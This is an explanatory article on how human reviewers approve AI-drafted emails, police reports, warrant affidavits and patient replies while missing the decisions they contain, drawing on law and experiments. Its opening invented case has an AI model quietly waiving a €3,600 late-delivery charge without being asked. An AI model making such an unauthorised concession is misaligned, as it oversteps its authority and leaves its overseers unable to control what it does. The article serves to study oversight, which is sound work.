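# When Human Reviewers Approve the Text and Miss the Decision

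## What a reviewer reads and what an approval decides

In human review, a person must approve a piece of work before it takes effect. Companies, hospitals, courts and software teams have long reviewed junior colleagues' work this way, and they now do the same with text, code and plans that AI systems write. An approval usually accepts the wording and also puts into effect any decision the wording contains, so a reviewer can judge the wording well and still miss the decision.

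Take an invented case. Marlow Instruments has ordered €60,000 worth of castings from a foundry, and the contract makes the foundry pay 2% of the order's value for each week of delay. The foundry writes that it will be three weeks late. Marlow's AI assistant drafts a reply for Tom Reyes, a purchasing manager, to approve:

> Dear Ms Okafor,
>
> Thank you for letting us know about the delay to order 4417, and for your frank account of the trouble with the furnace. We understand that the castings will now reach us on 24 March rather than 3 March.
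>
> We value working with you and see no need to apply the late-delivery charge in this case. Please send the revised packing list when you have it.
>
> Kind regards,
> Tom Reyes

Reyes reads the assistant's draft through. The tone is friendly, the grammar is sound, Ms Okafor's name is spelled correctly, and the order number and dates match the foundry's message. He presses send. In eleven words in the middle of a paragraph, the assistant had waived the charge, so Marlow has now given up €3,600, and the foundry may well expect the same next time. Marlow could instead have claimed the whole charge, claimed half, traded the waiver for a discount on the next order, or thanked Ms Okafor and left the charge for later.

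The *artifact* is what the reviewer is asked to approve. In this case it is an email, but it could also be a report, command, plan or code change. The *surface text* is the wording the reviewer reads. The *underlying decision* is the choice that takes effect on approval, which here is the waiver. One artifact can contain several decisions, and a reviewer who notices one may still miss the others.

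### Three ways past a reviewer

Suppose the draft ran to two pages, with the sentence about the charge near the end, after a long passage on packing lists. Reyes reads the opening and skims the rest. The waiver is then an *unread decision*, one that was in the material he had but that he did not read. A shorter draft would help him, and so would stating the waiver at the top.

Suppose instead that the draft never mentions the charge and only has the sentence "We are happy to confirm 24 March as the new delivery date." If the contract counts weeks of delay from the agreed date, moving the date cancels the charge. The waiver is then an *unstated decision*, one that the text under review does not mention, so Reyes cannot find it however carefully he reads the draft. He needs the contract clause, or a note of what the new date costs.

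In another case, the draft is the one printed above, and Reyes does read the sentence about the charge. He thinks waiving it is a decent gesture, but he doesn't work out the sum or ask whether he has the authority to give it away. This is an *unquestioned decision*, one the reviewer sees and accepts without testing. Reyes lacked a reason to stop, such as the figure of €3,600 beside the sentence or a rule that large waivers go to the finance department.

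These three labels are for comparing the cases that follow and are not established terms in the research literature. A case can fit more than one label. If Reyes never opened the contract attached to the draft, the waiver was missing from the email but present in the material he had, so it counts as unread.

Testing a decision often requires evidence from outside the document. Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in operational risk, describes a court case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in the opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. AI-generated transcripts in the case carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber. Hopkins notes that nobody found the problem by rereading the same pages more closely.

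### The catch rate as a product

A reviewer stops a faulty decision only if a chain of events holds. The decision has to be in the material, the reviewer has to read it, and the reviewer has to see what is wrong and do something about it. The *catch rate*, the share of faulty items that reviewers stop or correct, is therefore a product:

catch rate = P(decision is in the material) × P(reviewer reads it) × P(reviewer recognises the fault and acts)

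The second probability applies only to decisions that are in the material, and the third only to decisions that the reviewer has read. An unstated decision usually fails at the first, an unread one at the second and an unquestioned one at the third. The third also covers reviewers who see a fault but let it through. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists fear of the consequences and a lack of real authority among the reasons. Its example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

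Suppose Marlow's assistant drafts 1,000 replies in a month, and 100 of them make a concession that the company would have refused. The concession appears somewhere in the material in 80 of those cases. Reviewers read the relevant sentence in half of the 80, or 40. They recognise the problem and stop the email in 40% of those, or 16. The catch rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, and 84 bad concessions go out.

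Marlow then buys a model that writes better. With the old one, reviewers also sent back 150 sound drafts each month for stiff phrasing and typing errors. Now they send back 20. The *approval rate*, the share of all submitted items that reviewers approve, rises from 83.4% to 96.4%. The catch rate stays at 16%, because the new drafts don't state concessions more often or more prominently, and reviewers learn nothing about the contracts from them. A manager who watched only the approval rate would conclude that the drafts had become much safer to send.

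Better prose can raise or lower the factors. A plain sentence about the charge is easier to notice than a tangled one. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers as a sign of accuracy, which would lower the third factor. This position paper gathers other people's studies and doesn't estimate how large the effect would be in a case like Marlow's.

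Any single remedy can also raise the catch rate only so far. If every Marlow reviewer read every word, the second factor would rise to 1, but the catch rate would only double, to 32%. Even perfect reading and judgment could not raise it above 80% as long as a fifth of the concessions were missing from the material.

The formula leaves out two things. The first is how many sound items the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects every draft has a perfect catch rate but is useless, so a catch rate means little without that number. The second is what happens after the review. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, another case Hopkins describes, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found the invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. Hopkins would tie each approval to a specific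 version so that nobody can quietly swap the text afterwards.

### Rubber stamps, automation bias and the irony of automation

A *rubber stamp* is an approval given without any examination that could have led to refusal. Reyes's approval was a real check on the email's surface text, since he would have sent the email back over a misspelt name. But it was a rubber stamp for the waiver, because nothing he looked at could have led him to refuse it.

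Concern about this kind of approval is older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and aircraft, where engineers were replacing manual control with computers and keeping a human operator to monitor them. Designers automated because they thought people were unreliable, yet they left operators the tasks they could not automate. One of these was monitoring, which people do poorly. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are."

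A company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator cannot check each step in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked whose decision should prevail if human judgment was inadequate for the task to begin with, and she called the human monitor's job an "impossible task". Where a person must follow the details, she recommended that the computer use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

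Her paper argues from other people's experiments, and the operators it discusses watched dials rather than reading prose. The "irony of automation" now usually refers to one part of her argument, that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its overseers get and the less ready they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, and connect it with "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests for permission stop attending to what they approve.

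*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka distinguished two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow the machine's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary readings from their other instruments. Reyes would commit an omission error by missing the effect of the new delivery date because the assistant raised no alarm, and a commission error by accepting the waiver because the assistant proposed it.

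Skitka's group tested 80 students on a simulated flying task. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

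Students with the aid followed its mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%. They still did better than students without it over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid helped overall but hurt performance when it was wrong, and those are the errors a reviewer is there to catch.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that both experts and novices become complacent about automation, and that simple practice does not fix this. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

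### Where the law locates the decision

European data protection law has had to settle which step in a process is the decision, because people's rights depend on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under EU guidelines from 2018, which Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a company cannot avoid this rule by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies machine-made profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. In its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), Britain's regulator, the ICO, similarly asks whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in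 the decision.

A harder case arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, faced it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and supplies the score to its business partners. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

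Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. On the effect, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The court held that producing a score is itself the decision when the score plays such a determining role in granting credit.

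The court declined to treat the score as a preparatory act and the lender's refusal as the only decision, because that would leave people like OQ with nobody to ask how the score was produced. The agency would not have to explain its logic because it would not count as having made a decision, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally do not have that information.

The ruling covers only credit scores on which the recipient "draws strongly", and Article 22 allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where national or EU law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted on the day of the judgment that the administrative court in Wiesbaden still had to determine whether German law provided a valid exception. The judgment did not rest on any measurement of how bank staff handle scores.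 It gives no percentage for "in almost all cases", and a high rate of agreement could in principle come from staff who examined each file and concurred. The court did not have to examine their reasons, because it was enough that the score played a determining role.

Article 22 would not cover Marlow's email, because a waiver between two companies is not a decision about a person's data. But the same reasoning applies. If Marlow's managers approve almost every concession the assistant drafts, the choice happens at the drafting stage, no matter who signs the email.

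The EU's AI Act approaches the matter from the overseer's side. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the provision, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
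- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

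Most of this list concerns the last factor in the catch-rate product, the ability to recognise a fault and act on it. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not expressly require a system to show overseers the choice their approval will put into effect. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, because Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and followed it anyway.

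These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The 2027 date applies to credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, so until then a borrower in OQ's position has to rely on Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment.

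## Police paperwork: search warrants and AI-assisted reports

Police officers submit search warrant applications to judges and incident reports to supervisors for approval. Researchers found that judges in Utah approved nearly every application, while supervisors in an experiment sent most reports back. Neither rate alone shows how many faults the reviewers caught.

### What a judge has to decide

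The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. With some exceptions, police need a warrant from a judge to search a home, and they often need one to draw a driver's blood or obtain a phone company's records. To get one, an officer sends the judge a sworn statement called an affidavit. The judge decides without hearing from the person affected, who usually doesn't know about the application.

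The judge has to decide whether there is *probable cause* and whether the warrant meets the requirement of *particularity*. There is probable cause if the facts would lead a careful person to believe that a crime has taken place and that evidence of it is in the place the police want to search. Courts have declined to put a number on this. When researchers asked 166 American judges in 1982 how certain they would have to be, the answers ranged from 10% to 90% and averaged about 45%. Particularity requires the warrant to describe the place and the things sought, and the facts to support a search of that scope. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) gives the example that if the police only have grounds to look for a large stolen television, a warrant to search small drawers would be unconstitutional.

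In a podcast interview, Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), Thorley mentioned some more basic faults: addresses that don't exist, and affidavits in which officers place the suspect in one home but ask to search another.

In Utah, officers apply through an electronic system called e-Warrants. They choose a template and fill in its fields, and the resulting affidavit generally has five parts:

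- an introduction with the jurisdiction, the officer and the alleged crime
- the property the police want to seize, and where it is
- the officer's training and experience, known as the "hero statement"
- the facts that are supposed to establish probable cause
- the formal request for a warrant.

The system alerts the judge on call, who opens the document and approves or refuses it. If the judge approves it, they issue a warrant that is already mostly filled in, often with the officer's own words. The judge reads the affidavit, but the warrant is what takes effect, and a mistake in the affidavit can carry over into the warrant.

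Later stages of a case rarely undo a judge's decision to approve a warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states. Defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of those cases and succeeded in 0.69%. Even when a court finds a warrant invalid, prosecutors can often use the evidence if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. The judges the researchers spoke to had no routine way of learning whether the searches they approved had found anything.

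### Three minutes a warrant

De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained records of 33,465 warrant applications submitted by more than 3,200 officers between March 2017 and January 2020 and reviewed by nearly 120 judges and magistrates. The e-Warrants system logs to the second when a judge first opens an affidavit and when the judge decides. The researchers counted the time between the two as the review time. They also had the text of most approved affidavits, but not of refused or withdrawn ones.

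The median review lasted 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved over 93% of warrant applications on first submission and over 98% once officers had revised and resubmitted some of them. Those figures exclude applications that officers withdrew. With those included, the rates were 89.9% and 97.0%.

Judges took a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds to refuse an application and 2 minutes and 50 seconds to approve one. The researchers think judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Some of the extra time may be typing, since a judge who refuses has to give a reason.

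Judges and academics who saw the early results suggested several innocent explanations for the speed, and the researchers tested them. Drunk-driving warrants are short and formulaic, and judges approved them in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds, but excluding them raised the median for the remaining approvals by only 21 seconds. Excluding resubmissions, where a judge might check only the corrected passage, raised it by three seconds. Excluding near-duplicate affidavits lowered it slightly.

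Warrant proceedings were already fast before electronic forms. In a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and others, observers watched 84 proceedings and recorded a median length of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

### Length against reading speed

The median approved affidavit had 979 words. The average adult reads nonfiction silently at about 238 words a minute, and judges are probably faster because they know the genre. De Figueiredo and colleagues therefore compared each approval with speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute, the fastest of which is close to scanning. They repeated the comparison with two shorter word counts, one that left out 188 words of standard wording and one that included only the facts, which they picked out with a language model. The table shows how long the median text of each kind would take to read.

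| Text | Median words | At 238 words a minute | At 350 | At 650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole affidavit | 979 | 4 min 7 s | 2 min 48 s | 1 min 30 s |
| Without standard wording | 791 | 3 min 19 s | 2 min 16 s | 1 min 13 s |
| Facts only | 465 | 1 min 57 s | 1 min 20 s | 43 s |

A judge reading at 350 words a minute would need nearly all of the median approval time to read the median affidavit, leaving almost none to consider it or issue the warrant. The authors conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

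A judge can reasonably skim some of an affidavit, such as an officer's hero statement that the judge has already read ten times. The median facts section takes an ordinary reader just under two minutes, which fits within the median approval time. But to decide particularity, a judge must also read the list of things to be seized, which is in a different part of the affidavit, and compare it with the facts. Even counting only the facts section, the researchers found many approvals that were too quick for a full reading at any of the speeds they tried.

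They also report almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and its review time (r = 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that this points to perfunctory reading. The evidence is weaker than it looks because a few extreme values can distort this kind of correlation, and the longest approval in the data lasted 43 hours, presumably because someone left the file open.

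The medians for different crimes suggest that judges did spend longer on longer documents. Affidavits about motor-vehicle offences had a median length of 659 words and a median approval time of 1 minute and 58 seconds. For vice and morals offences, both medians were roughly twice as high, at 1,416 words and 3 minutes and 49 seconds. In the paper's preferred regression, which controls for the judge's background, the district and the type of crime, every 600 extra words went with about one extra minute.

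The very fast approvals are harder to defend. Leaving aside drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 warrants in a minute or less. The median affidavit in this group had 1,008 words and the median review lasted 43 seconds, or about 1,400 words a minute. A tenth of these reviews took nine seconds or less. More than a third of the affidavits were near copies of another one, which happens when an officer applies for several warrants in the same investigation, and a judge who had read the first could reasonably approve the next one quickly. Duplication doesn't explain every case. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time "no-knock" search, in which police enter a home without announcing themselves, on the basis of an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts.

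### What the approved warrants contained

The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants, and then 40 that judges had approved within a minute. They expected most to be sound and a few faulty, and they did find several with thin or missing grounds.

In one case, officers had found a stolen gun under a passenger seat during a traffic stop. They asked to take DNA from the two people in the car, but the affidavit didn't explain what the DNA would help prove. In another, an officer had traced an illegal video to one internet subscriber and asked to search that person and everyone else who lived in the house. The officer had no evidence about the others and relied on his experience with similar cases.

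A judge approved a third warrant in 39 seconds. The officer wanted to search a phone for evidence of drug offences, but had apparently filled in the form wrongly, listing the "premises" to be searched as "[a] rose gold iPhone". The suspect's name appeared only in a few sentences at the end of the affidavit. The judge approved the prefilled text, and the final warrant allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector, without specifying the owner. The authors think the error was probably harmless in practice, but as written the warrant covered any phone that fitted the description.

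The phone warrant looks like an unread decision, because the fault was plain in the document the judge approved. The DNA case could be unread or unquestioned, and we can't tell which from a review time. The judge may have missed the gap between the gun and the swabs, or may have noticed the request and assumed there was a good reason for it.

The authors don't say how many of the 231 warrants fell short, so their reading gives examples of failure but not a rate.

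### Testing the inference

High approval rates could also mean that officers write good applications. Officers want their warrants approved quickly, they learn what judges accept, and the legal standard is fairly low. Suppose officers submit 1,000 applications and judges initially refuse 65, about the rate in Utah, and every refusal is correct. The judges caught every faulty application if there were only 65, but only about a third of them if there were 200, and the approval rate is 93.5% in both cases. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval or how long a proper review should take. The same problem arises with the high approval rates for commands that coding agents propose.

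Differences between judges give better evidence. Some judges approved nearly everything, while others approved less than 80%, and the gaps were large even within a single district. Some took seven times as long as others in their district. If the judges received applications of similar quality, either the lenient ones let through faults or the strict ones refused sound requests. Several officers said they sometimes held an application back until a judge they preferred came on shift. If they did this with their weaker applications, the lenient judges received more faulty applications than their colleagues and still refused fewer. These comparisons involve some guesswork, because de Figueiredo and colleagues had to infer from shift patterns which judge had refused an application. They left out two districts where they could not do this.

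The study rejects the idea that all of this is rubber-stamping, because judges refuse some applications and differ in how many. This is right for the system as a whole, but individual approvals can still be rubber stamps. A judge who approves a new thousand-word affidavit in nine seconds, for example, has not examined it. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the legal journal Jotwell in December 2025, found its concerns persuasive despite the missing baseline.

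The timestamps overstate reading time when a judge opens a file and then takes a phone call, and they include the time spent issuing the warrant. They could also understate it. Some judges said the software had logged them out mid-review, and logging back in might have restarted the clock. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that restarted clocks would probably not show up in the data they received.

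The state's courts dispute the findings. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026), the Utah Judiciary said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the authors chose not to make the corrections it suggested. It put the average review at about 12 minutes. The quoted text didn't identify the inaccuracies, and KSL reported no reply from the authors. In their own article, they say they held dozens of discussions with judges and court administrators, followed up on the problems raised, and found no evidence of serious errors.

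The judiciary's average of 12 minutes is compatible with the study's median of three, because a few files left open for hours will pull an average far above the typical case. The study's own average was almost 23 minutes before 17 extreme values were removed and 9 minutes after. Utah Public Radio reported the same pattern in earlier state data, where the average review took about eight minutes although judges approved nearly 60% of warrants in under three. The possibility that the underlying records are wrong is a more serious objection, and only a check of the disputed records could resolve it.

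Some Utah groups have proposed making judges explain in writing why they signed a warrant, The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported. A judge who had to write one sentence connecting the DNA swabs to the gun would at least have had to look for the connection. De Figueiredo and colleagues prefer random audits by other judges and regular feedback on what searches found. They doubt that a required minimum review time would help, since a judge could wait it out without reading more of the affidavit.

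### Reports drafted from a recording

A police report also leads to decisions, though less directly than a warrant does. It is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that reports shape judgments about probable cause, detention before trial and plea bargains. A supervisor who approves a report lets other people rely on it when they make those decisions.

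Some officers now start their reports from an AI draft. Axon, a company that makes police body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and a language model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo according to Jotwell, turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in the blanks, edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes it into the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that the draft disappeared once the officer closed the window. Without the original draft, a supervisor could not check what the officer had changed.

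The model works from the transcript, so it can't draw on anything that people saw but did not say. Suppose an officer stops a car and sees the driver push something under his seat. Without mentioning it aloud, she asks him to step out and searches the car. The draft can move smoothly from the stop to the search and leave out the reason for it. Unless the officer adds what she saw, her supervisor receives a well-written report without the one fact that might justify the search. The supervisor could still discover the gap by asking why she searched the car. Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients also have to notice what is missing.

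The officer is the first person to review the draft and the only reviewer who was at the scene. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the Just Science podcast for justice professionals, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer worried that officers would skim a draft because it reads better than anything they could write. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said that an officer's account of non-verbal behaviour is often more valuable than a record of what people said, especially when someone is lying.

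An officer's memory may not be a reliable check either. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report. Errors in such a report could distort people's memory of the incident, and the researchers found that actively reviewing the report only partly protected them. These participants had read about the incident rather than attended it, so the effect on an officer who was present could be smaller.

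### Ninety-two supervisors and eighty reports

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, tested the next stage of review with his colleagues (Adams et al., 2026). They recruited 92 officers of sergeant's rank or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for almost 22 years on average. The team gave these reviewers 80 police reports from a randomised trial, without telling them which 20 had been drafted with Draft One. The trial was probably the one in *No Man's Hand* (2024), where Adams's team found that Draft One did not help officers write reports faster. The reviewers produced 354 evaluations, in which they rated qualities such as clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness, and said whether they would approve the report.

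A computer analysis showed that the AI-assisted reports used more complex language and were harder to read. The supervisors rated the two groups of reports about equally overall, but rated the AI-assisted ones lower for accuracy (p = .038). If AI assistance made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Adams told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the estimated effect would move a report from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile for perceived accuracy.

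This is moderate evidence. The researchers compared six ratings, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one p-value will fall below .05 by chance. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about .008. All six ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports. If each rating were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time, but they are not six independent results because the same people rated the same reports. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not how many errors the reports contained.

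The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in both groups. Adams and colleagues say this matches earlier estimates of how often real supervisors approve a report on the first attempt.

They could not tell which reports involved AI. Their AUC score was 0.50, which is what random guessing would produce. A score of 1 would mean that they always found an AI-assisted report more suspicious than a conventional one. This is a problem for policies that expect supervisors to spot AI text. Dowd (2026), a retired police chief writing for the website Police1, asks whether supervisors are "prepared to recognize it", and the experiment suggests that experience alone does not prepare them.

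Supervisors don't need to know who wrote a report, however, as long as they can find its faults. The more serious result is that they gave the AI-assisted reports lower marks for completeness, a known weakness of the tool, but still approved them just as often as the others. Their ratings also didn't track either of two objective measures of reading difficulty, one of which was Flesch Reading Ease, a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

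The ACLU is more optimistic and thinks the low accuracy ratings show that AI prose does not fool experienced police managers. The ratings partly support this, but a report needs approval to go forward, and the lower ratings did not lead to fewer approvals.

### Refusals that miss the fault

These supervisors refused nearly four in five reports, far more than the Utah judges, who at first refused about one application in sixteen. Yet the supervisors did not provide good oversight, so a high refusal rate is not enough.

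The supervisors refused 78% of the AI-assisted reports and 78% of the conventional ones, so AI drafting made a report no more likely to be sent back. If every AI-assisted report lacked something the officer saw but did not say aloud, the supervisors' catch rate would have been 78%, but refusing 78% of all reports at random would have separated the two groups just as well. A refusal also helps only if it leads to the right correction. If a supervisor returns the report of the car search because of a vague opening paragraph, the officer can fix the paragraph, resubmit, and still leave out what she saw.

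The supervisors may still have had good reasons for many refusals. Conventional reports have faults too, and the equal approval rates don't show that refusals were random within each group. The sample is also small. If the evaluations were spread evenly over the 80 reports, only about 88 were of AI-assisted reports, and about 19 of those ended in approval. With so few, a real difference of several percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

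Adams and colleagues want supervisors to learn a different standard of quality that gives weight to whether a non-specialist can follow the report and to what the recording could not have captured. On Just Science, Adams also suggested a new order of work, which he had not tested. The officer would first write rough notes or dictate an account, the model would organize that material, and the officer would then check the result sentence by sentence. This would put the driver's movement into the material before the model started writing, so the supervisor would no longer have to notice that it was missing.

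## Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply can check it against the patient's message on the same screen, whereas a supervisor approving a police report may have no way of knowing what the officer saw and left out. Even so, doctors in the main experiment on AI-drafted replies let about two thirds of the faulty drafts through.

### How a polite reply carries a clinical decision

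Nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, a secure website or app where people can write to their doctors between visits. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that the COVID-19 pandemic raised the number of messages 157% above its pre-pandemic level and that it has stayed high. Doctors often answer them outside working hours.

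More than 100 health systems use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The model receives the patient's message, usually with part of the medical record, and the doctor sees the draft below the message. The doctor can edit the draft and send it, or write a reply from scratch.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The model drafted a reply suggesting that the medication might require some change in diet. A doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

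Someone checking the model's draft for tone and grammar could easily approve it. But sending it would mean deciding that the woman should keep taking the drug and change her diet, without a test or an appointment. The doctor's question leaves that decision open until the woman answers.

Language models drafting replies to patients often propose a treatment plan when a doctor would ask about symptoms. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared clinicians' replies with drafts from three small models given only minimal instructions. About 82% of the drafts contained a treatment plan, compared with 19% of the clinicians' replies. Only 2% of the drafts asked about symptoms, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies. The gap may be narrower in ordinary practice, because in two of the three test sets clinicians wrote their replies for the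 study and had a list of recommended themes that included questions. After the researchers trained the models on examples built around those themes, 29% of drafts asked about symptoms and 31% contained a treatment plan.

### Twenty doctors and eighteen drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, editing the drafts and then "sending" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors.

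| Fault in the draft | Kind | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt medicine name | False statement | The correct name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement | Current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | The symptoms in the patient's message |
| A child's diabetic emergency taken for a stomach bug | Omission | The symptoms in the message about the child |

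The emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a severe lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. It can look like a stomach virus because it can cause vomiting and stomach pain, but it can kill without prompt hospital treatment. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and a parent who followed it would probably have kept the child at home.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four faults, and only one doctor corrected all four.

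Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed the fault in each draft, so at least four per draft must have edited the reply and left the fault in. An edited reply is therefore weak evidence that the doctor checked the advice.

The published figures don't show that doctors missed omissions more often than false statements. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the child's emergency. The average implies about 53 misses across all 80 reviews of faulty drafts, which leaves about 13 for each of the other three drafts. So only about two more doctors missed the emergency than missed each of the other faults, and they missed the blood-clot omission no more often than the misspelt medicine. The faults differed far more in how much they could have harmed a patient than in how often doctors missed them.

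In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted them, and 80% said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Three quarters thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, doctors could be even less vigilant in a clinic, where faulty drafts may be rarer than four in 18. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* summarises a separate simulation with 100 cancer cases, in which 7.7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a safety risk if a doctor sent them unedited. But doctors may take more care in a clinic than in a simulation, where they know that no patient is waiting for the answer.

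The experiment was small. For a fault that 13 of 20 doctors missed, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 41% to 85%. There was no comparison group of doctors who answered the same messages without a draft, so we can't tell how many would have overlooked the child's emergency anyway. No one could have been harmed, so the experiment measured how often doctors missed errors but not how often such errors injure people.

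The drafts came from models that are now old. A newer model might well recognise the emergency and produce fewer faulty drafts, but that would not by itself make doctors better at catching the faults that remain.

### Noticing what is absent

There is still good reason to expect omissions to be harder to catch than errors in the text. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, explains that to find an omission, a reviewer has to recognise what is absent rather than correct what is present. A doctor can check outdated vaccination advice against what they know, but when a draft gives advice about a stomach virus and doesn't mention ketoacidosis, they have to think of that diagnosis themselves from the symptoms, after reading a plausible explanation for them.

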